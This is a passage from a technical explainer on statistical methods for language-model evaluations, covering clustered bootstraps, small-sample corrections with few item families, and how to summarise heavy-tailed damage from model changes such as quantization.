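In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 200 groups of related papers and asked for a research proposal based on each group. A judge model compared the proposals in pairs, making six comparisons per group and 1,200 in total. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11–27%, equivalent to design effects of 1.2 to 1.6. With both methods, all 10,000 resamples gave the same ranking of the four models, because the gaps between the models were large relative to the intervals.

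In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study, the families came from the test procedure. Before asking a model to check a solution, they showed it one of 50 earlier exercises in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. Each exercise preceded about nine of the 465 solutions, so an unusual exercise could affect all nine. Resampling exercises instead of individual items widened the intervals for their main result by a median of 14%. Across all the comparisons, the median was 7%, and about a quarter of the intervals became narrower. Intervals can narrow by chance when the true correlation within families is close to zero, because the estimated correlation may then be negative. This doesn't justify switching back to resampling items whenever that gives the wider or more convenient interval. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also simulated data with the same structure and found that the cluster bootstrap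 had 94% coverage, close to the intended 95%, but they had 50 families.

The increase is much larger when each family has many near-repeats. Nadaf used the question as the unit of analysis, and the interval for the 27.7% misalignment rate ran from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the 2,100 answers as independent would have given an interval less than a third as wide, about 25.8% to 29.6%.

### Leaving out one family at a time

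An interval doesn't show which families the result depends on. To find out, the analyst can remove each family in turn and recompute the estimate, which takes only eight calculations in the running example:

| Family left out | Mean damage of the rest (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.235 |
| F | 0.069 |
| G | 0.226 |
| D | 0.254 |
| A, B, C, E or H | 0.263 to 0.269 |

Without F, mean damage falls by 71%, and the drop in accuracy shrinks from 12.5 points to 2.9. Removing any other family changes the mean by at most 0.04 nats. A developer who learns this should keep F in the data, because the damage there is as real as the lack of damage elsewhere, but has reason to report the result with and without it. The developer also has reason to write new families that resemble F, which would show whether F is a fluke or one example of a wider weakness.

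METR found a similar dependence when it removed the public tasks, about 15% of the total, from its suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. This was mainly because the model had scored highly on the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

The check can miss a problem that two families share. If G had been as badly damaged as F, removing either one would have left the other in the data, and the mean would have stayed high. With eight families, the analyst can also remove each pair in turn, which takes 28 calculations.

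Leaving out families can also test a model that predicts damage, for example from a prompt's length or subject. The analyst fits the model without one family, predicts that family's results, and repeats this for every other family. METR used this method to compare curves relating task length to success. It left out whole families because tasks in the same family can be so similar that fitting the curve to some of them would reveal the results of the others. The curve that predicted best had the same slope for every AI model, whereas METR normally fits a separate slope for each. This suggests that each AI model's data were too noisy to estimate its slope well.

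## Intervals and tests when there are few families

In the running example, the interval for mean damage is −0.08 to 0.55 nats using the clustered standard error and 0.02 to 0.58 nats using the cluster bootstrap. Both intervals are too narrow, because eight families are too few to estimate reliably how much families vary. A standard correction widens the first interval to −0.17 to 0.64 nats. Yet an exact test on the same eight families is significant (p = 0.031).

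### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

Any sample of families lies closer to its own mean than to the true mean. So with G families of equal size, the mean squared deviation from the sample mean is on average only (G − 1)/G of the true variance, or 7/8 for eight families. The cluster bootstrap has the same bias because it treats the sampled families as the whole population.

The standard error also varies from sample to sample, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 does not allow for this variation. If the eight sampled families happen to be similar, for example, the standard error will be small. If family means are normally distributed, the probability that the interval contains the true value equals the probability that a t-distributed variable with G − 1 degrees of freedom falls within ±1.96√((G − 1)/G). The second column of the table gives this probability.

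| Families | Coverage of ±1.96 clustered standard errors, normal family means | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap, as measured by Qiu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 (repositories) |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.53 (repositories) |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 (repositories) |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.91 (repositories) |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 (templates) |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.93 (templates) |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.97 (templates) |

The last column comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. In the GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench experiments described earlier, Qiu also counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the score on the full pool. With one repository, every resample is the same, so the interval has no width. With two repositories of equal size, a percentile interval runs from one repository's score to the other's. It contains the true value only if one score is above that value and the other is below, which happens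 about half the time.

The close agreement between the two columns is partly luck. Tests with 50 templates used a fifth of the available pool, which probably explains why coverage exceeded 95%. The ten templates came from three difficulty levels, so each level had only three or four to resample. On SWE-bench, drawing every repository with equal probability also biased the score downwards by three to four points.

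### Borrowing the correlation from earlier tests

Qiu's remedy is to multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, taking ρ from a pilot or earlier results rather than from the test itself.

With a pilot of 15 source questions, coverage on the tests with few templates rose to between 0.93 and 0.98. On SWE-bench, where the results of three earlier coding agents were enough to estimate ρ, coverage was 0.94 to 0.95, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. On GSM-Symbolic with ten templates, pilots of six and nine questions gave slightly lower coverage than 15, at 0.90 and 0.91.

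The correction failed when Qiu scored a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten, partly because the pilot gave very unstable estimates of ρ. A pilot also takes many model calls for a developer who uses it only once. The one for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for a full evaluation. A pilot makes more sense for a team that tests many versions of a model and can reuse the estimate.

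These results are for single models' scores. For a change to a model, ρ has to be estimated from the damage done by earlier changes, and a new change's damage may cluster differently. The correction also estimates the overall variance from the test itself. This is fairly safe for right/wrong scores, whose variance depends only on accuracy. But the variance of damage in nats depends heavily on whether the sample includes a family like F, even when ρ is known.

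### A t interval on the family means

The simplest correction treats each family's mean damage as a single observation. With G family means that average x̄ and have standard deviation s (dividing by G − 1), the 95% interval is

$$\bar x \pm t_{G-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{G}}$$

where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. In the running example, s is 0.481 and the standard error is 0.170. The multiplier for seven degrees of freedom is 2.36, so the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.64 nats, and the two-sided p-value is 0.21. The multiplier rises quickly as families become fewer, to 3.18 for four families and 12.7 for two.

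Family means often differ in precision, because some families have more items or more variable ones. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, used a theorem from Bakirov and Székely (2005) to show that the t-test remains valid in this case. If the family means are independent and normal with a common true mean, a two-sided test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of at most 5% whatever their variances, and the rate is highest when the variances are equal.

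With unequal variances, the test can be very conservative. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) simulated a version that compares two sets of groups. That version rejected between 0.018% and 4.95% of true null hypotheses, depending on the variances, and often failed to detect small real effects that an adjusted permutation test detected.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the family means to be roughly normal. Ibragimov and Müller expect them to be, because each mean averages many observations. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) object in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that they needn't be when all the observations in a group share an effect, because averaging doesn't remove it. For example, if a model change breaks a skill that a template requires, writing 500 variants of the template will not bring the distribution of its mean damage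 any closer to normal.

Family F suggests that the family means are far from normally distributed. Its mean is 2.42 standard deviations above the average, and the maximum possible in a sample of eight is 2.47. Suppose one family in ten resembles F and the rest resemble the other seven. The true mean damage would then be about 0.20 nats, but 43% of samples of eight would contain no family like F. The t interval from the other seven families runs from −0.03 to 0.17 nats, which misses the true value. So even the t interval's coverage could be well below 95%.

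### Families of different sizes

The t interval estimates the family-weighted mean. An analyst who wants the item-weighted mean can use *CR2*, a correction to the clustered standard error that Bell and McCaffrey proposed in 2002. For a mean over n items, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{CR2}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \frac{S_g^2}{1-p_g}}$$

Here S_g is the sum of family g's deviations from the overall mean, and p_g is the family's share of the items. A large family moves the overall mean towards its own mean, which makes its deviations look too small. Dividing by 1 − p_g corrects for this.

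Bell and McCaffrey also adjusted the degrees of freedom for the t distribution. If the items are independent and have equal variances, the adjusted number is

$$\nu = \frac{1}{\sum_g p_g^2 + \sum_{g \ne k} \frac{p_g^2\,p_k^2}{(1-p_g)(1-p_k)}}$$

When the families are of equal size, the degrees of freedom equal G − 1, and CR2 gives exactly the t interval on the family means. The correction matters when one family is much larger than the rest. If F again has 20 items instead of five, with the same mean damage, the item-weighted mean is 0.55 nats.

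| | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustered | 0.33 | 1.96 | −0.09 to 1.20 |
| CR2 with adjusted degrees of freedom | 0.41 | 2.65 | −0.52 to 1.63 |

The degrees of freedom fall from 7 to 4.5 because more than a third of the items are now in one family. Even 4.5 may be too high, since the formula for ν assumes unrelated items. A stricter alternative, CR3, is equivalent to recomputing the mean without each family in turn, and gives a standard error of 0.47. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, simulations suggest that CR3 is usually the most reliable of the clustered standard errors, although tests that use it sometimes reject too rarely. Pustejovsky and Tipton's *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2018) extends CR2 to hypotheses about several parameters at once, and their R package clubSandwich does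 the calculations.

Econometricians are still working on a harder version of the problem, in which only a few groups receive a treatment, such as a law adopted by two states. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) found that standard tests at the 5% level could reject a true null hypothesis about a third of the time. Recomputing the estimate without each group in turn helped considerably, but the tests could still reject too often when few groups were treated. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) proposes another correction and concludes that no method is best in every setting.

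A paired evaluation mostly avoids this difficulty because both models answer the items in every family. The difficulty returns if the analyst asks whether the change harmed one kind of family more than another. For example, a comparison of two programming families with six others depends mainly on the two programming families.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, compared 13 tests of a regression slope on simulated data with 5 to 30 groups. Each group had 30 observations that shared a random effect, and the null hypothesis was true. The table shows how often some of the tests rejected it at a nominal 5% level.

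| Test | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring groups | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% |
| Clustered standard error | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| CR3 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| BCa bootstrap | 16.1% | 10.6% | 8.7% |
| Bootstrap-t, resampling whole groups | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

BCa was hardly better than the ordinary clustered standard error, so its correction for skewness does not make up for having few families. The standard errors did poorly partly because they were used with a normal multiplier. With ten groups and a multiplier from the t distribution, tests using CR3 rejected 5.4% of the time.

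The *wild cluster bootstrap* keeps every family, including F, in every artificial sample. To test whether mean damage is zero, the analyst tosses a coin for each family, reverses the sign of all its damage scores on tails, and then recomputes the t statistic. The analyst repeats the tosses and the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of recomputed statistics at least as extreme as the original.

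Cameron and colleagues also applied their methods to a health insurance study with eight years of data, treating each year as a group. When they tested whether the effect of a tax change was 0.040, the p-value was 0.043 from the normal distribution, 0.090 from a t distribution with six degrees of freedom and 0.070 from the wild cluster bootstrap. Resampling whole years with the bootstrap-t gave 0.209, which they considered implausibly large. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend running the wild cluster bootstrap routinely, at least as a check on the standard formula.

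### Exact sign-flipping

With eight families there are only 2⁸, or 256, ways to assign the signs, so a computer can try them all. When the families are equally large, this gives the same p-value as the permutation test with random signs described earlier, applied to family means instead of items. The reason is that

$$t^2 = \frac{(G-1)\,\bar x^2}{Q - \bar x^2}$$

where Q is the average of the squared family means. Reversing signs doesn't change Q, so ranking the assignments by the size of t is the same as ranking them by the size of the mean.

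The test is exact, even for small samples and non-normal data, if the families are independent and each family's damage is distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis. The result is most extreme when all the families move in the same direction. Only two of the 2^G assignments do this, one in each direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2^G. With five families that is 0.0625, so the test cannot be significant at the 5% level. With six it is 0.031, and with eight it is 0.008.

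Two families in the running example, C and E, have a mean of exactly zero, so reversing their signs changes nothing. The other six all got worse. Of the 256 sign assignments, eight give a mean as far from zero as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 8/256, or 0.031.

When there are few families, Webb recommends drawing multipliers from six values instead of +1 and −1. Pesaran and Xie cite this advice for 12 families or fewer. The extra values allow finer p-values, but the test is no longer exact.

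The t-test's p-value of 0.21 and the sign-flip test's 0.031 come from the same eight numbers. The t interval estimates the size of the mean, and family F raises the standard error almost as much as it raises the mean. If F were the only damaged family, t would be exactly 1 however large the damage. The sign-flip test checks whether the differences are symmetric about zero. Because all six families moved in the same direction, its p-value would be the same if F had lost 0.01 nats instead of 1.40.

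A small sign-flip p-value is therefore evidence that the change tends to damage families, but it gives little information about how much. As with the item-level test, it doesn't prove that the true mean is positive, since the sample may have missed a few families that the change greatly improves.

The analyst can also turn the sign-flip test into an interval by subtracting each candidate value from every family mean, repeating the test, and keeping the values it doesn't reject at the 5% level. Here the interval is 0.01 to 0.71 nats. It is valid for the mean only if family damage is symmetric around the mean, and the long tail towards F makes that doubtful. For mean damage, the t interval is safer to report, with the sign-flip test as separate evidence about direction.

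The evidence from the right/wrong scores is weak by both methods. Families F, D and G had net losses of correct answers, B had a net gain of one, and the other four had no net change. Half of all sign assignments give a net change at least as large as the observed one, so the sign-flip p-value is 0.5. The t interval runs from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 38. McNemar's exact test, which ignores families, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625.

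Independence between families matters just as much here. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, tested a method for undoing the effect of the order in which a model was trained on two data sources. The method did better than random edits for all 12 pairs of sources. If the pairs were independent, the two-sided p-value would be 2/2¹², or about 0.0005. But some pairs shared a source, so Sweeney reported the agreement descriptively, without a significance test.

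### How many items the normal approximation needs

The *central limit theorem* (CLT) states that the average of many independent quantities is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each one. Miller's case for normal intervals relies on this generality, since the same approach works for single scores, paired differences and clustered questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items.

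A simulation study tested interval methods on right/wrong scores. For each setting, it drew 100 values of the true accuracies and, for each value, generated 200 data sets of each size, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. It measured coverage at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%.

| Data | How they simulated it | Methods with good coverage at small sizes |
|---|---|---|
| One model, independent questions | Every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely | Bayesian interval, Wilson interval |
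| One model, clustered questions | Each cluster has its own accuracy, scattered around the model's | Bayesian interval from a clustered model |
| Two models, same questions | Correlated scores, with positive correlation more likely | Bayesian intervals |

A Bayesian interval is calculated by updating a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, with the results. Normal and bootstrap intervals were too narrow in all three settings, even when clustered standard errors were used for clustered questions. With 100 independent questions, the normal interval still covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. The simulation design implies coverage of about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three.

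Most of that shortfall comes from samples in which the model gets all or none of the questions right, because the normal and bootstrap intervals then have zero width. If every accuracy is equally likely, so is every number of right answers, and the probability of such a sample is 2/(N + 1), which is 50% with three questions and 18% with ten. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in real results on a 20-question test of tool use. The normal interval is much less misleading for a model that gets 30 of 40 unrelated questions right, because that score isn't close to either extreme.

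The comparison also favours the Bayesian methods because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same priors that the analysis used, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues checked other distributions of accuracy and found that Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of normal intervals, which is reassuring but a weaker result.

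For one model and independent questions, they recommend a uniform prior. After S right answers out of N, the model's accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For two models tested on separate questions, the analyst draws an accuracy from each distribution and subtracts one from the other. For paired scores, they assume that each question has two correlated normal variables, one for each model, and that a model answers correctly when its variable is positive. The analyst draws the two accuracies and the correlation from their priors, weights each draw by the probability it gives the observed scores, and resamples the draws in proportion to those weights. They do not combine this paired model with their model for clustered questions, so neither model fits a test like the running example.

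The dispute with Miller is mostly about sample size, and both sides accept normal intervals for thousands of independent questions. The accuracy of a normal interval depends on how many independent pieces of information determine the estimate. DROP has 588 passages, so a normal interval with clustered standard errors is reasonable for it. A test with 5,000 variants of eight templates has only eight families, so the normal approximation is no better than with 40 items. For paired right/wrong scores, accuracy also depends on the number of discordant pairs. The simulated models' underlying correlation averaged only a third. A compressed copy usually agrees more closely with its original, so it will have fewer discordant pairs than the simulations did, and normal intervals may be even less accurate.

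### Partial pooling and the prior

A *hierarchical model* treats the average damage in each family as a draw from a wider population of families:

$$d_{ig} = \mu + a_g + e_{ig}, \qquad a_g \sim N(0, \tau^2), \qquad e_{ig} \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here μ is mean damage across the population, τ is the standard deviation between families and σ is the standard deviation within them. The model's estimate for a family with m items is a compromise between the family's own mean and the overall mean:

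$$\hat\theta_g = B\,\bar d_g + (1 - B)\,\hat\mu, \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}$$

Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The estimate for a family with few items, or very noisy ones, moves further towards the overall mean. In the running example, the usual variance estimates are 0.19 between families and 0.21 within them, so B is 0.82. The estimate for F falls from 1.40 to 1.19 nats, while those for C and E rise from zero to 0.04. Partial pooling makes a developer less likely to overreact to one bad family, but it can also hide a real fault. The model assumes that items vary equally within every family, although most of the variation is in F and G.

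The interval for μ depends mainly on τ, and eight families contain little information about τ. A Bayesian analyst must choose a prior for τ, and that choice can determine whether the result looks significant. The intervals below assume a fixed within-family variance of 0.21 and a flat prior for μ. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero, so it favours small values of τ.

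| Prior for τ | 95% interval for mean damage (nats) |
|---|---|
| τ is exactly zero | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 nats | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 nats | −0.14 to 0.61 |
| Every value equally likely | −0.21 to 0.68 |

The prior with a scale of 0.1 makes a τ above 0.2 nats unlikely, although the estimate from the data is about 0.43. Data from eight families can't fully outweigh this prior, and the resulting interval excludes zero. The two wider priors give intervals similar to the t interval. With 80 families, the choice of prior would matter much less.

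A prior that looks neutral can be a strong assumption. In the clustered model of Bowyer and colleagues, a parameter d controls how closely each cluster's accuracy follows the model's overall accuracy, and the correlation within clusters is 1/(d + 1). They give d an exponential prior with a mean of 1, so the median correlation is about 0.59. This prior suits GSM-Symbolic, where Qiu measured a correlation of 0.74. But it gives only about a one in 8,000 chance that the correlation is below 0.1, and the median on SWE-bench was 0.034. With 12 repositories, the prior would probably outweigh the data and make the interval much too wide.

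A developer who has tested earlier changes on similar families can use the variation in damage between those families to set the prior for τ. This is the same kind of outside information that Qiu's pilot provides. Without such data, it makes sense to choose a wide prior before seeing the results and report how the interval changes under a different prior.

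## Why a mean misdescribes heavy-tailed damage

The mean damage in the running example is 0.235 nats. Of the 40 items, 35 have less damage than that, and four have at least five times as much. Those four account for 7.7 of the 9.4 nats of total damage, while the other 36 average only 0.05 nats. The mean therefore describes neither the typical item nor the badly damaged ones. It is also hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on how many rare, badly damaged items the test happens to include.

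### What a heavy tail is

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if large values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution. With an exponential tail, each extra nat of damage makes an item rarer by the same factor. The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto tail, in which the probability of damage D above a large value x is

$$P(D > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Doubling x divides this probability by 2^α. The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2.

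Damage from quantization can have a long tail. *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, a post on Hugging Face, reports how far 11 compressed copies of a Meta model shifted from the original in their next-token probabilities. In the copy with the lowest mean shift, the median was 0.06 nats and the mean 0.16, but one token in 1,000 shifted by more than 4.2 nats (the 99.9th percentile). That copy also had the largest single shift of any copy, at 28 nats. Ranking copies by mean could also give a different order from ranking them by 99.9th percentile. A 44-gigabyte copy had a lower mean than a 42-gigabyte one (0.22 against 0.24 nats) but a higher 99.9th percentile (11.7 against 5.0 nats).

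Those figures don't show the direction of each change. Mintlify's documentation page for llama.cpp, a program for running compressed models, gives an example that does. The median token probability hardly moved, but the 0.1% of tokens with the largest losses fell by at least 56 percentage points, and the 0.1% with the largest gains rose by at least 27.

### Missing the rare items

Suppose a change improves 99% of items by 0.01 nats each and worsens the rest by 0.99 nats each. The true mean damage is zero, but 67% of tests with 40 unrelated items would include none of the damaged ones. Every item in such a test improves by the same amount, so the standard error is zero and a t-test would show an improvement with no uncertainty. All the scores are between −1 and 1, so the variance is finite. A small test can therefore be as misleading with bounded scores as with unbounded ones.

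The variance estimate is even more sensitive to rare items than the mean, because it squares the deviations. In the running example, the four worst items account for 98% of the sum of squared damage, and removing the 3-nat item alone would halve the variance. A test that misses the worst items therefore underestimates both the damage and the uncertainty.

If the tail is heavy enough, even a large sample doesn't solve the problem. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (Egger, Ji and Wang, 2026) estimates tail indexes below 2 for trade, migration and investment between countries. It proves that when the index is below 2, the usual variance estimate for its regression grows without limit as data accumulate. With n observations and a tail index of α, the regression's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/α), and the same rate applies to a simple mean. If α is 1.5, halving the error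 takes eight times as many observations instead of the usual four.

### No guaranteed interval without a bound

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful confidence interval for the mean exists without some restriction on the possible distributions.

Whatever the distribution of damage, replacing one item in 1,000 with an item that loses 1,000 nats raises the mean by about 1 nat, yet 96% of 40-item tests contain no such item and look exactly as before. An interval that is valid in both cases must allow for that extra nat. Replacing one item in a million with one that loses a billion nats raises the mean by 1,000 nats, and a 40-item test will almost never include the item responsible. Rarer items with larger losses can raise the mean without limit, so a guaranteed interval can't have a finite upper end.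 *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the theorem to show that guaranteed intervals of finite length require bounded data. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) gives the equivalent result for tests, which is that a one-sided test with a guaranteed 5% false alarm rate has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference.

Zhu and Duchi show that a known minimum value is enough for a valid lower limit on the mean. Damage in nats can have a minimum, because loss can't fall below zero and so no item can improve by more than its original loss. But a minimum doesn't give an upper limit on the mean (Chen, 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). The analyst can't solve this by first finding an upper limit for the variance, because that is impossible for the same reason. So a test may be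 able to prove that a change did harm, but without further assumptions it can't prove that the average harm was small, which is usually what a developer wants to know before release.

An upper limit becomes possible if the analyst caps damage, for example by counting anything above 5 nats as exactly 5, but the estimand is then mean capped damage. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) describes an interval for bounded data that is valid at any sample size. If damage must lie between −1 and 5 nats, that method gives −0.26 to 2.0 nats for the eight family means in the running example, compared with −0.17 to 0.64 for the t interval. Raising the cap to 20 nats increases the upper end to 7.5 with the same data.

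Hoeffding's inequality, a better-known guarantee, gives an upper end of 3.1 nats with the 5-nat cap. The t interval has a much lower upper end only because it assumes a well-behaved tail. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) describes a choice between methods that make unrealistic assumptions, such as the t interval, and valid methods that provide little information.

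### Why the bootstrap of the mean can fail

The bootstrap also needs a finite variance. When the variance is infinite, the largest value remains a substantial part of the total variation however large the sample is. The resampled means then depend heavily on how many copies of that value each resample contains, as they did with family F. This effect would fade as the sample grew if the variance were finite. Because it persists, two large samples from the same population can give quite different bootstrap distributions. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved this for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) then showed that a finite variance is necessary for the method to work with probability 1.

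One remedy is to draw fewer than n observations in each resample. Egger and colleagues used it on their data and got intervals 2.3 to 2.7 times as wide as the standard ones. Each resample has to be large but still contain only a small fraction of the data, which is impossible with eight families.

Nobody has shown that damage in nats has infinite variance, and 40 items are too few to settle the question. Moon points out that even when the variance is finite, a bootstrap can't produce an event that is absent from the observed items.

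### Other ways to summarise the damage

The table gives seven summaries of the 40 items, then the same summaries recalculated as if the worst item had lost 30 nats instead of 3.

| Summary | Running example | Worst item loses 30 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.235 nats | 0.91 nats |
| Median | 0.05 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 10% | 0.07 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 90th percentile | 0.3 to 1.1 nats | 0.3 to 1.1 nats |
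| Mean of the worst 10% | 1.9 nats | 8.7 nats |
| Tail index α, from the four worst items | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Tail rate above 1 nat | 10% | 10% |

The median and the trimmed mean describe typical damage and are stable because they ignore the extremes. This can be useful when the extremes don't matter. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) argues that the median loss per token can track a language model's quality better than the mean, and links the disagreement between the two in some distilled models to changes in the shape of the loss distribution. The extremes do matter for a release decision, and trimming 10% from each end of the running example removes the four items a developer most needs to see. A trimmed mean makes more sense if the extreme scores are likely to be measurement errors.

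A high quantile is the damage that a stated share of items exceed. It doesn't show how far they exceed it, and in a small sample it may not be well defined. Ranked from least to most damage, the 36th and 37th items lost 0.3 and 1.2 nats, and common conventions for the 90th percentile give 0.3, 0.39 or 1.11, depending on whether and how they interpolate between the two.

The mean of the worst items reflects their severity. Financial analysts call it *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) or expected shortfall. *SHARP* (2026), an evaluation of social harms from language models, uses the mean of the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety comparison. Its formula averages every score at or above the quantile. In the running example, applying this formula to the worst 10% would include the 0.3-nat item and give 1.6 nats instead of 1.9.

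CVaR has the same problems as the mean and is estimated from fewer items. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) notes that changing a single data point can badly distort the usual estimate of CVaR. Yamai and Yoshiba's *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (2005) criticises quantiles for ignoring the losses beyond them, but finds that CVaR needs a larger sample than a quantile does for the same accuracy. For data with finite variance, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) gives an error guarantee that depends on the number of items times the square of the tail share, so an analyst who moves from the worst 10% to the worst 5% needs four times as many items to keep the same guarantee.

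When damage is rare, CVaR may add no information beyond the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that if failures are rarer than the tail share, CVaR is a fixed multiple of the mean. For example, if a change damages 4% of items and leaves the rest unchanged, the worst 10% contain all the damage, so their mean is ten times the overall mean.

The analyst should calculate CVaR from the paired differences rather than subtract one model's CVaR from the other's. If a change fixed the original model's worst answers but made an equal number of others just as bad, both models would have the same CVaR.

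### Estimating the tail index

The tail index describes how quickly damage becomes rarer as it gets more severe. The Hill estimator uses the k largest values and the next one below them:

$$\hat\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{d_{(i)}}{d_{(k+1)}}\right]^{-1}$$

Here d₍₁₎ is the largest damage, d₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on. In the running example, the four worst items give an α of 0.56, which implies an infinite mean. The three worst give 1.8, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance. The two worst give 2.04, which implies that both are finite.

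Much larger tests can have the same problem. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether tail shape distinguishes language models with similar means and CVaRs. Four open-weight models completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou measured tail shape with the index ξ, which equals 1/α for a Pareto tail, so a higher ξ means a heavier tail. For an exponential tail, ξ is zero, and for a tail with a hard upper limit, it can be negative.

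In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a model with and without noise added to its inputs. The estimated ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a gap of 0.28, and a goodness-of-fit test showed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the gap was 0.009. The pilot had estimated ξ from only the 5% of scores above a threshold, which left 100 per condition. By Zhou's formula, a gap estimated from so few scores has a standard error of about 0.26, so the pilot's gap of 0.28 was weak evidence.

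The formula also gives the number of scores above the threshold (*exceedances*) that each condition needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of Δξ:

$$n_{\text{exc}} \ge \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1 + \xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}$$

For a gap of 0.10 and a ξ near zero, the requirement is about 1,570 exceedances. If 5% of scores exceed the threshold, that takes about 31,400 prompts, while a 40-item test would have two exceedances. The requirement would be 3.6 times as large if ξ were 0.9.

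The bounded toxicity scores also looked heavy-tailed. At the 95th percentile, ξ was between 0.91 and 1.21 for the four models, which suggests very heavy tails. At the 99th percentile, the estimate for one model was −1.01 because many of its scores were just below 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, all four estimates at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and zero, so the tails were light.

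Zhou attributes this to the upper limit on the scores. The change of scale probably matters too, since taking the exponential of a variable with an exponential tail produces a Pareto tail. Likewise, damage that has an exponential tail in nats has a Pareto tail as a ratio of probabilities. A claim that damage is heavy-tailed therefore needs to specify the scale.

Even on the log-odds scale, one of five thresholds produced an apparently clear gap of 0.14 between two models. The gap disappeared at nearby thresholds, and none of the six pairs passed all of Zhou's checks. This doesn't prove that tail shape is uninformative, because only one pair had similar enough means and CVaRs for a fair test. That pair's gap was 0.095, just below Zhou's minimum of 0.10, and the procedure would detect a true gap of exactly 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

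Zhou also rescored the completions by their improbability under another model, and the standard tail distribution did not fit the new scores. The extreme completions included web code, boilerplate and stray formatting. A tail made of several unrelated faults may have no single shape to estimate, and the same could be true of the damage in families F and G.

### The case for fitting the tail

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, reaches the opposite conclusion about tail shape. (This is a different Wang from the one who measured prediction noise.) The study put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight models. Pairs of language models scored the severity of each error in half-point steps up to 4, which stands for a major fabrication. Wang then borrowed a formula from earthquake research, in which N is the number of errors with severity m or higher:

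$$\log_{10} N = a - b\,m$$

With each extra point of severity, errors become ten times rarer if the slope b is 1 but only about three times rarer if b is 0.5, so a lower slope means a heavier tail.

Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 models, 85 had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but confidence intervals for b that did not overlap. That count uses scores based on human ratings. With the language-model judges, it was 31. Wang also required a minimum number of errors above each model's cut-off, the severity at which the fit begins.

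| Minimum errors above the cut-off | Models remaining | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 30 |
| 50 | 18 | 22 |
| 100 | 11 | 13 |
| 200 | 9 | 10 |

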